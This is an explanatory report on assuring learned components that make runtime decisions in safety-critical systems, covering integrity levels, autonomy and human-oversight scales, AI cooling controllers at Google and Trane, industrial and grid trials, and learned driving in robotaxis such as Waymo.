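# Assurance of machine-learning components that make runtime decisions in safety-critical systems

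## What does it mean for a learned component to make decisions at runtime?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people or cause serious damage. Examples include aircraft, cars, railway signals and nuclear reactors. For decades, engineers have written the software for these systems as explicit rules. In machine learning, an algorithm instead adjusts the numbers inside a model, usually a neural network, until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. The model's behaviour therefore comes from those examples rather than from written rules. A learned component is any part of a system that engineers produce this way.

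Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. For a learned component, much of this work depends on whether its output is used at design time or at runtime, and the same network can be used for both. At design time, engineers use the model to design, analyse or test a system, and they check the result before the system operates. A runtime decision is an output that affects what the system does while it is operating, with no time for full human review.

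### One network, two jobs

Suppose a carmaker has a network that marks the pedestrians in a camera image and estimates the distance to each. An engineer first runs it offline on an archive of recorded drives to find the moments when someone stepped into the road. She uses those moments to choose a rule for how close a pedestrian must be, at a given speed, before the car brakes hard. The network misses some people and marks some lamp posts as people, but this does little damage because she can look through the clips, discard the lamp posts, check the stopping distances by hand and try the rule on a test track with a dummy. Only the rule goes into the car, and any colleague can read it.

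A tool used like this can fail most of the time. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK nuclear regulator, points out that a design tool needs to produce only one good design, provided that the engineers' evaluation can pick it out.

Now the carmaker installs the same network in the car and connects it to the brake. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres a second, and once the brakes engage it needs roughly 14 metres to stop on a dry road. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, that leaves 11 metres, or 0.8 seconds, for the network to find the person and for the brakes to engage. That is too little time for anyone to review a clip. The engineer who would have noticed the lamp post is not in the car, and the driver may need most of the 0.8 seconds just to react.

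The inputs also change, which is easier to overlook. The archive was finite, so the engineer could eventually have checked every clip in it, but a street keeps supplying images that nobody has recorded. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) distinguishes closed worlds, which engineers have fully mapped and modelled, from open worlds, which contain novel obstacles and behaviour. Nobody can trust a learned model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, and coverage is hard to define for camera images because every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel.

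ISO's (2024) technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, similarly distinguishes AI that helps to design a safety function from AI that runs inside one. It also covers systems in which AI controls the equipment and conventional safety functions guard it.

### Hazard, risk and approval

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, uses a washing machine to illustrate the related terms. The spinning drum and the water are hazards. The hazardous event is someone opening the door mid-cycle, and the consequences range from a wet floor to crushed fingers. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. For the braking network, hazardous events include the car failing to brake for a person and braking hard for no reason with a lorry close behind.

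No system has zero risk, so engineers work to a tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given context. A system counts as safe when its risk is below that level. The National Academies note that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military service, and that the Wright brothers accepted far more danger than any passenger would today.

Verification checks that a part, or a stage of the work, meets its specification. Validation checks that the finished system does what its intended use requires. Verifying the engineer's rule means checking whether the code brakes at the stated distance, while validating it means checking whether a car with that rule stops for people. The network is awkward to verify because no document states the correct output for every possible image. Adelard observes that, in practice, the training data serves as the specification.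 In certification, an authority or authorised body formally confirms that a product meets stated requirements.

These judgements hold only for stated conditions. The operational design domain is the set of conditions (place, weather, speed, traffic and so on) in which the system is meant to work, such as dry motorways in daylight. Building a device that decides whether a particular image meets a condition like "daylight" is much harder than writing the condition into a document, and Adelard thinks it may be infeasible in some cases with current technology.

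### Integrity levels

An integrity level is a grade for how reliable a safety function must be, given the harm its failure could cause. The most widely used scale comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. The scale has four safety integrity levels (SILs). The National Academies suggest traffic lights as a candidate for level 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls for level 4.

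| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The per-demand column and the risk reduction derived from it apply to functions that the system calls on less than once a year on average, such as an emergency shutdown. The hourly column applies to functions in more frequent or continuous use. A level 3 function in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure in about 1,140 years. A level applies to a particular safety function, not to a device or a whole system. Carmakers use a related scale that runs from A to D.

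The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) calculates how likely a typical process-plant safety function is to fail when needed. The function closes valves when pressure climbs too high, using three voting pressure sensors, a pair of processors that makes the decision, and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. Its probability of failure per demand is 0.00129, which falls in safety integrity level 2. Almost all of that comes from the valves and sensors. The electronics that make the decision contribute 0.0000019, about 0.15% of the total. If a learned component made the decision instead and missed one dangerous condition in a hundred, it would become the largest source of failure, raising the total to about 0.011 and dropping the function to level 1.

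That comparison is imperfect because the Association's figures cover random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks. A network's errors are systematic, meaning that they are present from the end of training and appear whenever an input triggers them. Adelard accepts this in principle but finds it more practical to treat the errors as random, because nobody can characterise in advance the inputs that cause them. A learned component's failure rate therefore depends partly on its surroundings. The same network fails more often on a street where it receives more of the inputs it handles badly.

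The National Academies illustrate the size of the gap with ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. An error rate of 5 per cent on ImageNet counts as excellent, while critical subsystems must achieve failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The comparison is rough, because a mislabelled photograph is not a dangerous failure and a car's camera captures the same pedestrian in dozens of frames, so the network has several chances to detect them. But the frames are similar, so a network that misses a person in one may well miss the same person in the next.

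The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that the standard's software tables mark AI as "not recommended" from safety integrity level 2 upwards. Lundteigen reads the edition more strictly, as not permitting AI at all. Voting on a third edition of the standard's first part closed on November 13, 2026, and the IEC (2026) still lists it as in development. The draft that the British standards body BSI published for comment allows some classes of AI algorithm, one of them only with extra requirements from a separate specification.

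### Where the component sits in the control loop

Engineers describe a machine that acts on its surroundings as a loop. Sensors measure the world, software interprets the measurements, a planner chooses an action, and actuators such as brakes, valves and motors carry it out. The action changes the world, and the sensors then measure the result.

Learned components mostly occupy the middle of the loop. The pedestrian network interprets, while other networks plan. For example, reinforcement learning trains a network by trial, error and reward to produce a policy, which maps the observed state of the world to a control action. A single network can also handle every step from camera image to steering command.

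A network that only interprets its input still makes a runtime decision if nothing else in the loop can contradict its interpretation. In the example car, hand-written code sends the command to the brake, but the network is that code's only source of information about pedestrians. The code brakes when the network classifies something as a pedestrian and does not brake otherwise.

The loop can also make small errors worse. Adelard says the output of learned components is often a "poorly behaved function of the inputs", so a slight change in a measurement can produce a large change in the output. If a learned component controls a valve, sensor noise on an otherwise steady signal may make the valve swing back and forth.

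### Frozen models and models that keep learning

Most of what engineers can establish about a learned component applies to one particular version of it. A frozen model is trained before deployment, and its parameters stay fixed in operation. A continuously learning model keeps adjusting its parameters with the data it meets in use. This lets it adapt to new surroundings and operator feedback, but it soon differs from the model that was tested. Engineers would have to show that every change the model could make to itself is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Adelard assumes frozen models in its analysis unless it states otherwise.

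Designers can avoid this problem if the component cannot affect the safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a model that shows plant operators how a gas leak is likely to spread. A separate emergency shutdown system, built on conventional logic, operates independently of the model. Because of that separation, the designers can allow the model to update itself online.

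A frozen model can still lose accuracy through distribution shift, a difference between the inputs the model receives in operation and those used to train and test it.

### Four levels of autonomy

Adelard sorts uses of AI by how much the AI component may do without a person's agreement. At the two lower levels, the component takes no action itself.

| Level | What the component does | Example |
|---|---|---|
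| Information | Supplies facts and leaves the interpretation to the operator | Retrieving plant documents on request |
| Advice | Suggests an action, which an operator must actively accept | Flagging a person on a security camera feed |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions of limited scope; an operator can veto them | Adjusting the flow through one pipe |
| Full autonomy | Plans complex sequences of actions across several systems, with little oversight | A vehicle that plans its own route |

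The engineer's use of the pedestrian network at a desk counts as advice, because Adelard puts AI for design work at that level. The braking function is closest to limited control because it operates one actuator, although in practice the driver can rarely veto it in the 0.8 seconds available. Real systems can straddle levels. Adelard recommends trying out any assurance framework on the levels up to limited control before attempting full autonomy. With full autonomy, it is unlikely to be possible to list every sequence of actions, let alone find out which are safe.

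The line between advice and limited control depends on whether the person who must approve a recommendation can check it first. Suppose a gas alarm goes off during the night shift, and a screen recommends opening the vents on the east side of the building. The operator has thirty seconds to press "accept". Calculating the spread of the gas independently would take an hour, and the company bought the model because nobody on the night shift knows how to do it. Almost any operator would press the button, so the model in effect opens the vents.

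The value of the human check depends on how many of the model's errors the operator catches. Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong, and c the share of wrong recommendations that the operator catches. The plant then acts on bad advice in a fraction p(1 − c) of cases. If p is 1 in 100 and the operator catches nine errors in ten, that fraction is 1 in 1,000. At three in the morning, when c is close to zero, it rises to about 1 in 100, the same as if the model controlled the vents directly.

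The value of c also changes, and Adelard's account of overreliance gives several reasons why it falls. Operators assume that a model works equally well on all inputs, or that it has taken into account everything they can see themselves. They build up trust on easy cases and carry it over to hard ones, and some doubt their own ability to do the task at all. Commercial motives also lower c, since one reason to install such a model is to raise throughput or to employ less skilled and cheaper staff, who are less able to spot its mistakes. Operators can also trust the model too little, and ignore a real alarm after enough false ones. Better explanations from the model would be the obvious remedy, but Adelard judges that current "explainable" AI does not give operators explanations that are both correct and understandable.

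The same problem arises when the person can veto the system's decisions. A safety driver in an automated car has to notice that the car is driving unsafely and act early enough to stop it or avoid the collision. Adelard adds that organisations often put a human in the loop as a "liability sink", to take the blame for errors that the person could not easily have identified.

### Authority and harm are separate scales

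Adelard's levels measure authority, not how much harm a failure can do, which is the concern of integrity levels. Adelard lists the criticality of the function and the level of autonomy as separate factors in deciding how much human oversight a system needs. People confuse authority with potential harm, perhaps because designers often grant more authority in ambitious projects where more is at stake.

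A component's authority does not determine how much harm it can do. The gas adviser has almost no formal authority, yet a wrong recommendation could kill everyone in the building, while a robot that plans all its own movements inside an empty, locked room has full authority and can hurt nobody. The driving automation levels defined by the engineering society SAE, from 0 to 5, describe only how the car and the driver divide the work. A level 2 car, whose driver must stay ready to take over, can do far more damage at motorway speed than a driverless level 4 shuttle at walking pace.

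TR 5469 has another scale, which is easy to mistake for either of these. Its usage levels run from A1, for AI that makes automated decisions within a safety system, to D, for AI that has no effect on the safety function because the designers have kept the two apart. The hydrogen model is at level D because the plant has an independent shutdown system. If the plant removed that system and relied on the operator and the screen, the model and its authority would stay the same, but a wrong prediction could leave a leak burning.

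## Has AI moved from advice to control in buildings, factories and power grids?

A case shows that AI has moved from advice to control only if a learned component first recommended actions that people carried out, and it or its successor later performed the same function directly. The change must have happened in live operation at a named operator, with a measured result. This excludes simulations, patents, vendors' forecasts and announcements. For example, Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes a system that would control cooling equipment dynamically, but the trial has no result yet.

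By this standard the clearest case is the cooling of Google's data centres.

### Google's data centres

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which chillers, cooling towers and pumps remove. Operators and written rules determine the setpoints, which are the target values, such as a water temperature, that ordinary controllers maintain. Even ten pumps with ten speeds each allow ten billion combinations of speeds.

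Google (2016) described the advisory stage. Its engineers and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, trained a group of neural networks on past sensor readings to predict power usage effectiveness, the building's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computers. Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could avoid recommendations that would push the building past its limits. In a live test, engineers switched the recommendations on and off. With them on, cooling used 40% less energy, and the total energy used by everything except the computers fell by 15%.

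Operators carried out these recommendations by hand. In Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Jim Gao, who led the work and now runs a company that sells similar systems, recalls that they checked their email about every 15 minutes and typed in the new settings. He also remembers sitting with the operators at a site in Iowa and thinking the system's decisions had to be wrong. The group tried them anyway, and energy use dropped.

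Gao presents this as an example of machine creativity, but it also shows experts approving and carrying out a recommendation they did not believe. The risk was reasonable in a cooling plant, where temperatures change slowly and the people watching could reverse a bad setting. The same practice would be a poor one in a plant where a wrong action causes immediate damage.

The operators prompted the move from advice to control. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators said they had learned better practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but that carrying out its advice took too much effort and supervision. They wanted similar savings without the manual work. The human step was removed because it was tedious, not because anyone had shown that it was unnecessary.

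In the 2018 version, the system runs through the same cycle every five minutes:

1. It collects readings from thousands of sensors and sends them to Google's cloud.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature.
3. The system picks the combination that minimises energy use within a set of safety constraints.
4. The control system at the data centre checks the chosen actions against its own constraints and then carries them out.

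Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, two of which screen each action before it reaches the equipment. The system estimates its confidence in every candidate action and drops those with low confidence. The action it chooses from the rest must then pass two checks, first against constraints that the operators defined and then against separate constraints in the local control system. Both checks run in software that the network does not control, so an absurd setting from the network would still have to pass them.

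Three mechanisms apply while the system runs: continuous monitoring for constraint violations, constant communication between the cloud and the site, and a human override that takes precedence over any AI action. The other three handle the loss of AI control. The system fails over automatically to a neutral state if it violates a constraint, transfers control without abrupt changes to the equipment, and keeps the conventional rules ready as a backup. Gamble and Gao give no failure probability for any of the eight mechanisms, though a safety function with an integrity level would need one.

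At launch the system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the historical baseline. Nine months later the saving was around 30%, and the number of training examples had grown from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Google had confined the system to a narrower range of operation for safety, which reduced the savings. The system learned to use winter weather to make colder water than usual, which cut the energy needed for cooling.

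It is credible that performance improved, but the size of the improvement is less certain. Google compared the sites with their own past, so other changes there could explain part of the gain. Gamble and Gao say only that the system runs in "multiple" data centres, and they do not report how often the failover or an operator took over.

Little public information has appeared since. The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners of the corporate world?* (2022) reported that DeepMind's algorithms were still adjusting the data centres and that Google had begun to offer a similar service to its cloud customers. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that the industry still uses the 40% figure from 2016 as its benchmark. That figure dates from when people still entered the settings. Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, warns that such figures are often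 not comparable and may be a poor guide to savings at other sites.

### Was it reinforcement learning?

The trade magazine Electronics Cooling (2018) called Google's controller reinforcement learning, and Gao also uses the term. Gamble and Gao's announcement does not use it, and describes a system that predicts the effects of possible actions and picks the best. That description would also fit predictive control, an older technique in which a controller plans its next moves using a model of the system it controls. For this reason, Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, declines to count the data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning until a public primary source establishes it.

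This seems a little too strict. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), by a team from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, calls its core algorithm reinforcement learning and says it is similar to the one in Google's data centres. Rawat accepts the Trane system as reinforcement learning. The labels also overlap in practice. Despite its title, *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues) describes a different Google project, which regulated temperature and airflow inside a data centre, as reinforcement learning.

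The label "reinforcement learning" matters for assurance mainly because such systems explore, which means they sometimes take an action to learn from it even when another looks better. The Trane controller does this with a set probability, raising the scores of actions for which its networks predict different energy use. Google's announcement mentions only the opposite behaviour, discarding actions in which the system has low confidence. Whatever the technique is called, an engineer assessing such a controller needs to know whether it experiments on the live plant and what limits those experiments.

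### The Trane trials

Luo and colleagues ran their controller at two sites. One was a chiller plant that cooled several university buildings, and the other served a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The learned component had direct control, in the terms used here, because its outputs, which the paper calls "setpoint recommendations", went to the building management system and not to a person. That system could alter an action after its own safety checks or switch back to its normal rules.

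Every five minutes the controller read about 50 measurements and chose values for 12 settings, including which machines to turn on. It sampled around 100,000 combinations that respected the fixed limits on the settings. An ensemble of neural networks (several networks trained for the same task) then predicted the energy use of each combination, along with 24 other quantities that had to stay within bounds. The controller discarded a combination unless each of those quantities satisfied

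μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the networks' predictions, σ measures how much they disagree, α sets the degree of caution and u is the limit. Suppose a water temperature must not exceed 7.2 °C. The networks predict 7.0 °C on average with a spread of 0.4 °C, and α is 1. The sum is 7.4 °C, so the controller rejects the action even though the average prediction is acceptable. From the combinations that remained, it normally took the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement.

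This filter works only if the predictions are right, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, and the early ones were wrong in a way that ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal. The historical data came from the rule-based controller, which kept many settings constant. The networks could therefore predict energy use quite well from the state of the plant alone. Their predictions often did not depend on the settings at all, which made them useless for choosing between settings. The engineers caught the fault by changing one input at a time. For instance, they raised the chilled-water setpoint by half a degree Fahrenheit and checked whether predicted energy use changed as an expert would expect. They also came to prefer training data from days when the learned controller was running the plant, because it had taken a wider range of actions.

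The trials were better designed than Google's before-and-after comparison. Control alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's rules, so both ran in similar weather. The team excluded the first two hours of data after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. Over about three months per site, the learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It stayed within the comfort and operating limits about as often as the rules did.

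Savings in other buildings could be higher or lower than these. Trane had tuned its rules before the trials, so an average building would offer an easier baseline to beat. But the trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the controller saved most in cool weather with a light load. Machines running close to capacity leave less to optimise, so savings over a full year in a hot climate could well be smaller.

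The trials show that a learned controller can run a commercial cooling plant for three months and outperform a good set of rules. They are weaker evidence of a move from advice to control, because the learned controller replaced written rules directly, without an advisory stage. Rawat also stresses that these were two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

### Factories and hotels

There is less evidence from industry, and it is less favourable. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent et al., 2026) examines a learned controller for a heating network at a research factory run by the Technical University of Darmstadt. The network has a gas boiler, two units that generate both heat and electricity, and a heat storage tank. Engineers calibrated a simulation of the network until its total electricity and gas figures were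 within about 6% of measurements over two days. The controller trained in this simulation, then ran the real network for three days.

| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned | Live: rules | Live: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
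| Mean run of the generating units (hours; longer means less wear) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the learned controller beat the rules on every measure except wear. In the live run, it kept only a small advantage in emissions, and its temperature shortfall was three times that of the rules. Three days is a short test, and the two live runs started from different conditions, so the small differences in cost and efficiency may mean little, but the much larger temperature shortfall is harder to explain that way.

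The controller also behaved oddly, repeatedly switching the storage tank between charging and discharging and never using the second generating unit. This kept the network stable but did not exploit changes in the price of electricity, which was one of the reasons for trying a learned controller. Lademann and colleagues blame several design choices, including giving the controller no forecasts. The factory was at little risk, because conventional controllers still ran the pumps and valves, and the old rules took over whenever the temperature in a buffer tank left its permitted range.

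Lademann and colleagues found very few studies that put reinforcement learning into real industrial energy systems, and most of the work is still confined to simulation. Rawat's survey similarly describes field applications more widely as rare and seldom well documented. Lademann and colleagues' finding covers the supply of heat, cooling and power to factories, so it does not show how often learned components run chemical reactors or production lines.

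Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026, *From Data to Valves*) built a learned controller for the valves that feed chilled water to a hotel's air-conditioning units. Since September 19, 2026, it has run in shadow mode on 104 units. It receives live data and computes a valve position every five minutes, but the system only logs the result and does not act on it. The controller therefore has less authority than even an advisory system.

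Shadow running has already exposed problems. The controller's output swings between extremes on one class of unit that was not included in its training. Nobody can yet calculate the controller's effect on energy use because a meter is faulty. Tests during development also found that 78 of the 104 units reported their status as "active" while the software was sending no commands. An outsider counting active units would have wrongly recorded a large deployment of AI control.

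According to Ali and colleagues, replaying old data can show that a controller is fit to be tried, but only a period of real control can show that it saves energy. They estimate that confirming a 10% saving would take about four weeks, and a 5% saving about four months, even at a modest level of statistical confidence.

### How much could go wrong?

The table shows where each case falls on the scale of authority, from information to full autonomy, and separately rates the harm a wrong action could do. The harm ratings are judgements based on each system's function, because none of these sources reports an accident.

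| Case | Authority | Extent of live use | Plausible harm from a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Advice | Live test | Wasted energy, overheated servers |
| Google, 2018 | Limited control | Several data centres | The same, plus interrupted online services |
| Trane trials | Limited control | Two sites, about three months each | Discomfort; possibly worse in the clinic |
| Darmstadt heating network | Limited control | Three days | Insufficient heat, worn equipment |
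| Hotel valves | None (shadow mode) | 104 units, no commands sent | None until someone connects it |

Google's 2018 system adjusts many machines at once, so "limited control" describes it only loosely. The term still seems more accurate than full autonomy, because operators can leave AI control at any time and the local software enforces its own limits.

None of these systems is clearly safety-critical, though the clinic's could be if its chilled water cooled an operating theatre or a store of medicines. When cooling fails, the usual result is a repair bill, lost business or discomfort. This is probably a large part of why operators were willing to hand over control, and it limits how far their experience applies to systems that could kill people.

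### Power grids

Errors on a power grid can do far more harm. A grid has to keep generation and demand in balance from second to second, and a serious mistake can cut power to a whole region, including its hospitals and water pumps.

In grid control rooms, learned models are typically used at the levels of information and advice, and a person makes the decision. A model may forecast demand or wind farm output, sort large numbers of alarms by likely cause, help schedule which lines to take out of service for repair, or suggest a response to a fault.

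Many systems on the power grid act without human approval. Protective relays open circuit breakers within a fraction of a second of a fault, and automatic generation control adjusts power stations' output every few seconds to keep the grid's frequency steady. Both conventionally follow rules and formulas that engineers wrote, so neither is evidence that a learned component has taken control.

Forecasting is harder to classify as advice or control. Grid operators use software to calculate how much each power station should produce, and in many markets it does this every five minutes using a demand forecast. If a neural network produces the forecast and nobody reviews it first, the network influences how much power stations produce. Other parts of the system can correct its mistakes, since generation control responds to the actual grid frequency and operators hold spare capacity in reserve.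 A large error when reserves are low would be more dangerous.

Google's move from advice to control in cooling has no documented equivalent yet on a power grid. An equivalent would be a learned component that changes generation or switches lines on a live grid without approval, at a named operator and with a measured result. Rawat's survey includes no such case. Its field examples come from recommendation, bidding, dispatch, inventory, pricing, video encoding, chip design and building control. That is only weak evidence that no case exists, because the survey is written for economists and covers only reinforcement learning, and could easily miss a utility's own project.

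Google's approach is also difficult to copy on a power grid because, as Lademann and colleagues note, heating and cooling systems change slowly compared with grids. A data-centre operator may have minutes to cancel a new setting before the servers get too hot. On a grid, a disturbance can spread in seconds, so a human veto would offer little protection against a wrong switching action.

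## How much of driving and flying is now decided by learned components?

On public roads, learned components already make decisions too quickly for a human to veto, in vehicles that can kill people. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has about 4,000 cars that carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Aviation has moved far more slowly. A review from late 2024 found no AI components in commercial aircraft. Learned agents have flown a fighter jet, but only with pilots on board who were ready to take over.

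How much of a driverless car's driving is learned depends on how the developer built the control loop. The car can still contain a lot of hand-written code, so the number of driverless cars does not show how much driving is learned.

### How learning spread through the car

Perception was the first task given to learned components, because engineers had never managed to write good rules for it. No rule about pixel brightness picks out every pedestrian, but a network can learn to recognise pedestrians fairly well from labelled images. In the mid-2010s, a typical experimental car used networks to find objects and hand-written code for most other tasks. That code might assume, for instance, that a pedestrian would keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction.

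That assumption fails when road users react to each other. A cyclist approaching a parked van will swing out, and the driver behind her will slow down. Developers therefore trained networks on recorded traffic to predict several possible movements for each road user and the probability of each movement. They then extended networks to planning, where the networks propose paths for the car and hand-written code checks them or chooses among them.

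The most fully learned design is a single network that takes in sensor data and produces the path. As early as the late 1980s, ALVINN, a small network at Carnegie Mellon University, steered a van using coarse camera images. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) calls version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving a significant step towards this design in cars that people can buy. Drivers still had to supervise that version.

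### Modular and end-to-end systems

Take the pedestrian who steps out 25 metres ahead of the car. A modular system deals with her in stages and produces a readable result after each one:

1. Perception turns the sensor data x into a list of objects, y = f(x). One entry might be "pedestrian, 25 metres ahead, moving left at 1.5 metres a second, confidence 0.93".
2. Prediction turns the list into likely movements, z = h(y).
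3. Planning chooses a path that avoids them, p = g(y, z).
4. A controller converts the path into steering and brake commands.

Each of f, h and g can be a network or ordinary code. An end-to-end system computes the path p = F(x) with a single network F, and no part of F has to correspond to an object such as a pedestrian. In the simplest form of training, developers give F recordings of human drivers and adjust its parameters until its path is close to the driver's.

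| What an engineer wants to know | Modular system | End-to-end system |
|---|---|---|
| Did it detect the pedestrian? | Read the object list | Infer it from the path, or from an extra output |
| Which part caused a bad path? | Compare each stage's result with the recording | Probe the whole network by changing its inputs |
| Does the path stay 1.5 metres from cyclists? | Check it against the object list | Check it with a separate perception system |

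The question about cyclists matters most for assurance. A written rule about cyclists can't be applied unless something supplies their positions. If the network outputs only a path, a second system has to find the cyclists, and that system will probably be learned too.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping readable stages. Safety requirements concern objects, distances and movement over time, so engineers need a description of the scene in those terms. The paper proposes that perception supply, along with a label such as "pedestrian", the evidence for the label, where and when it holds, its uncertainty, and the conditions under which the network is reliable. When those conditions fail, perception should report "unknown".

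Their paper sets out a research agenda and does not test whether cars built this way crash less. They also accept that sensor noise and distribution shift carry over into the readable description. If the network misses a pedestrian, the planner receives a readable list that omits the pedestrian. An engineer can find the error afterwards and improve the next version of the software, but this does not protect the pedestrian the network missed.

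The main argument for end-to-end systems is that an object list discards information. A human driver notices that a pedestrian is looking at a phone or waving the car through, but a list of positions and speeds records neither. Training the whole system together also teaches the network which errors matter, whereas a perception network trained on its own may be penalised as much for missing someone behind a fence as for missing someone stepping off the kerb. These are good reasons to expect better driving on average, but end-to-end training does not make rare failures easier to find.

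Developers can also combine the two designs by training an end-to-end network to output a list of objects along with its path. The list helps with debugging, but the path may not depend on it, so a car that shows a pedestrian on its dashboard screen may still not brake for her.

### Driving models that use language

A vision-language-action model is a large network trained on images and text that also outputs actions, such as a path for a car. Developers hope that its general knowledge will help in scenes that rarely appear in driving data, such as one with a hand-written "road closed" sign. According to Zheng and colleagues, cars, drones and other machines increasingly include such models.

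Waymo's EMMA, a 2024 research model, takes camera images and writes out the car's path as text. Waymo said it could handle only a few frames at a time, used neither lidar (laser ranging) nor radar, and needed a lot of computation. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, a 2025 model, writes a short explanation of its choice before producing the path, for example that it is slowing because a cyclist is moving out. Nvidia reported a delay of about a tenth of a second. At 50 km/h the car covers 1.4 metres in that time, out of the 11 metres it had to spare in the pedestrian example, and a delay of a full second would use up all 11.

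The explanations may be less useful for inspection than they appear, because they are another output of the same network and may not describe what determined the path. Nvidia trained its model specifically to make its reasoning and actions agree, which suggests that they do not agree automatically. Zheng and colleagues would use such models only to help describe the scene, and leave the decision to separate software that engineers can check.

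Companies publish more about research models than about the software in their commercial cars, so outsiders cannot reliably estimate what percentage of a robotaxi's driving is decided by learned components.

### Cars with no human driver

How often cars drive themselves is much better documented. Waymo says it provides more than half a million rides a week (Nusca 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). It operates in 15 American cities (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The size of its fleet is less certain. The news site Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and a target of 8,000 by the end of the year (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The ride count and the October fleet size imply about 18 rides per car per day, which is believable for a taxi.

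Official data from California support the company's total. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the state's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September, or about 357,000 a week. The rest of the company's total, roughly 150,000 rides a week, would come from other states.

The fleet sizes and service areas in the next table are Bloomberg's estimates from September 2026, as reported by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, because Waymo says little about the size of its local fleets. The miles are those Waymo reports driving without a human driver through June 2026.

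| Area | Cars | Service area (km²) | Driverless miles (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 | 92.1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | over 1,200 | over 860 | 82.4 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 | 67.1 |
| Austin | over 300 | over 390 | 21.1 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 260 | 8.6 |

The five areas add up to 271.3 million miles, the same as the company's published total, so that total apparently leaves out its newer cities.

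The other large operator in these figures is Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese technology company Baidu. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a news report on Baidu's third-quarter results, puts Apollo Go in 30 cities, with about 34 million kilometres driven in the quarter and more than 390 million kilometres (about 240 million miles) in total. This total is not comparable with Waymo's, although the two look close, because Baidu counts "autonomous" kilometres, which may include tests with a person at the wheel. The 30 cities range from those where Baidu is only testing to those with a fully driverless service.

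Baidu also says that fully driverless rides in Shenzhen rose by about 170% in a quarter. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, notes that Baidu did not disclose the size of the Shenzhen fleet or the number of rides per car. The increase could come from more rides per car or from more cars. Besides Waymo and Apollo Go, Pony.ai, WeRide, Zoox and Tesla run robotaxi services.

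Remote staff can help when a Waymo car with no human driver runs into trouble. They may be able to get a car moving again when it is stuck behind a delivery van, but they cannot help in an emergency that lasts 0.8 seconds.

### When a whole fleet makes the same mistake

Thousands of robotaxis can run copies of the same software, so one flaw can affect many more cars than one bad human driver can. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driving on freeways without a person at the wheel. Three of its cars had driven into a closed construction area on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing the traffic. Waymo says the Highway 101 incident involved no collision or injuries.

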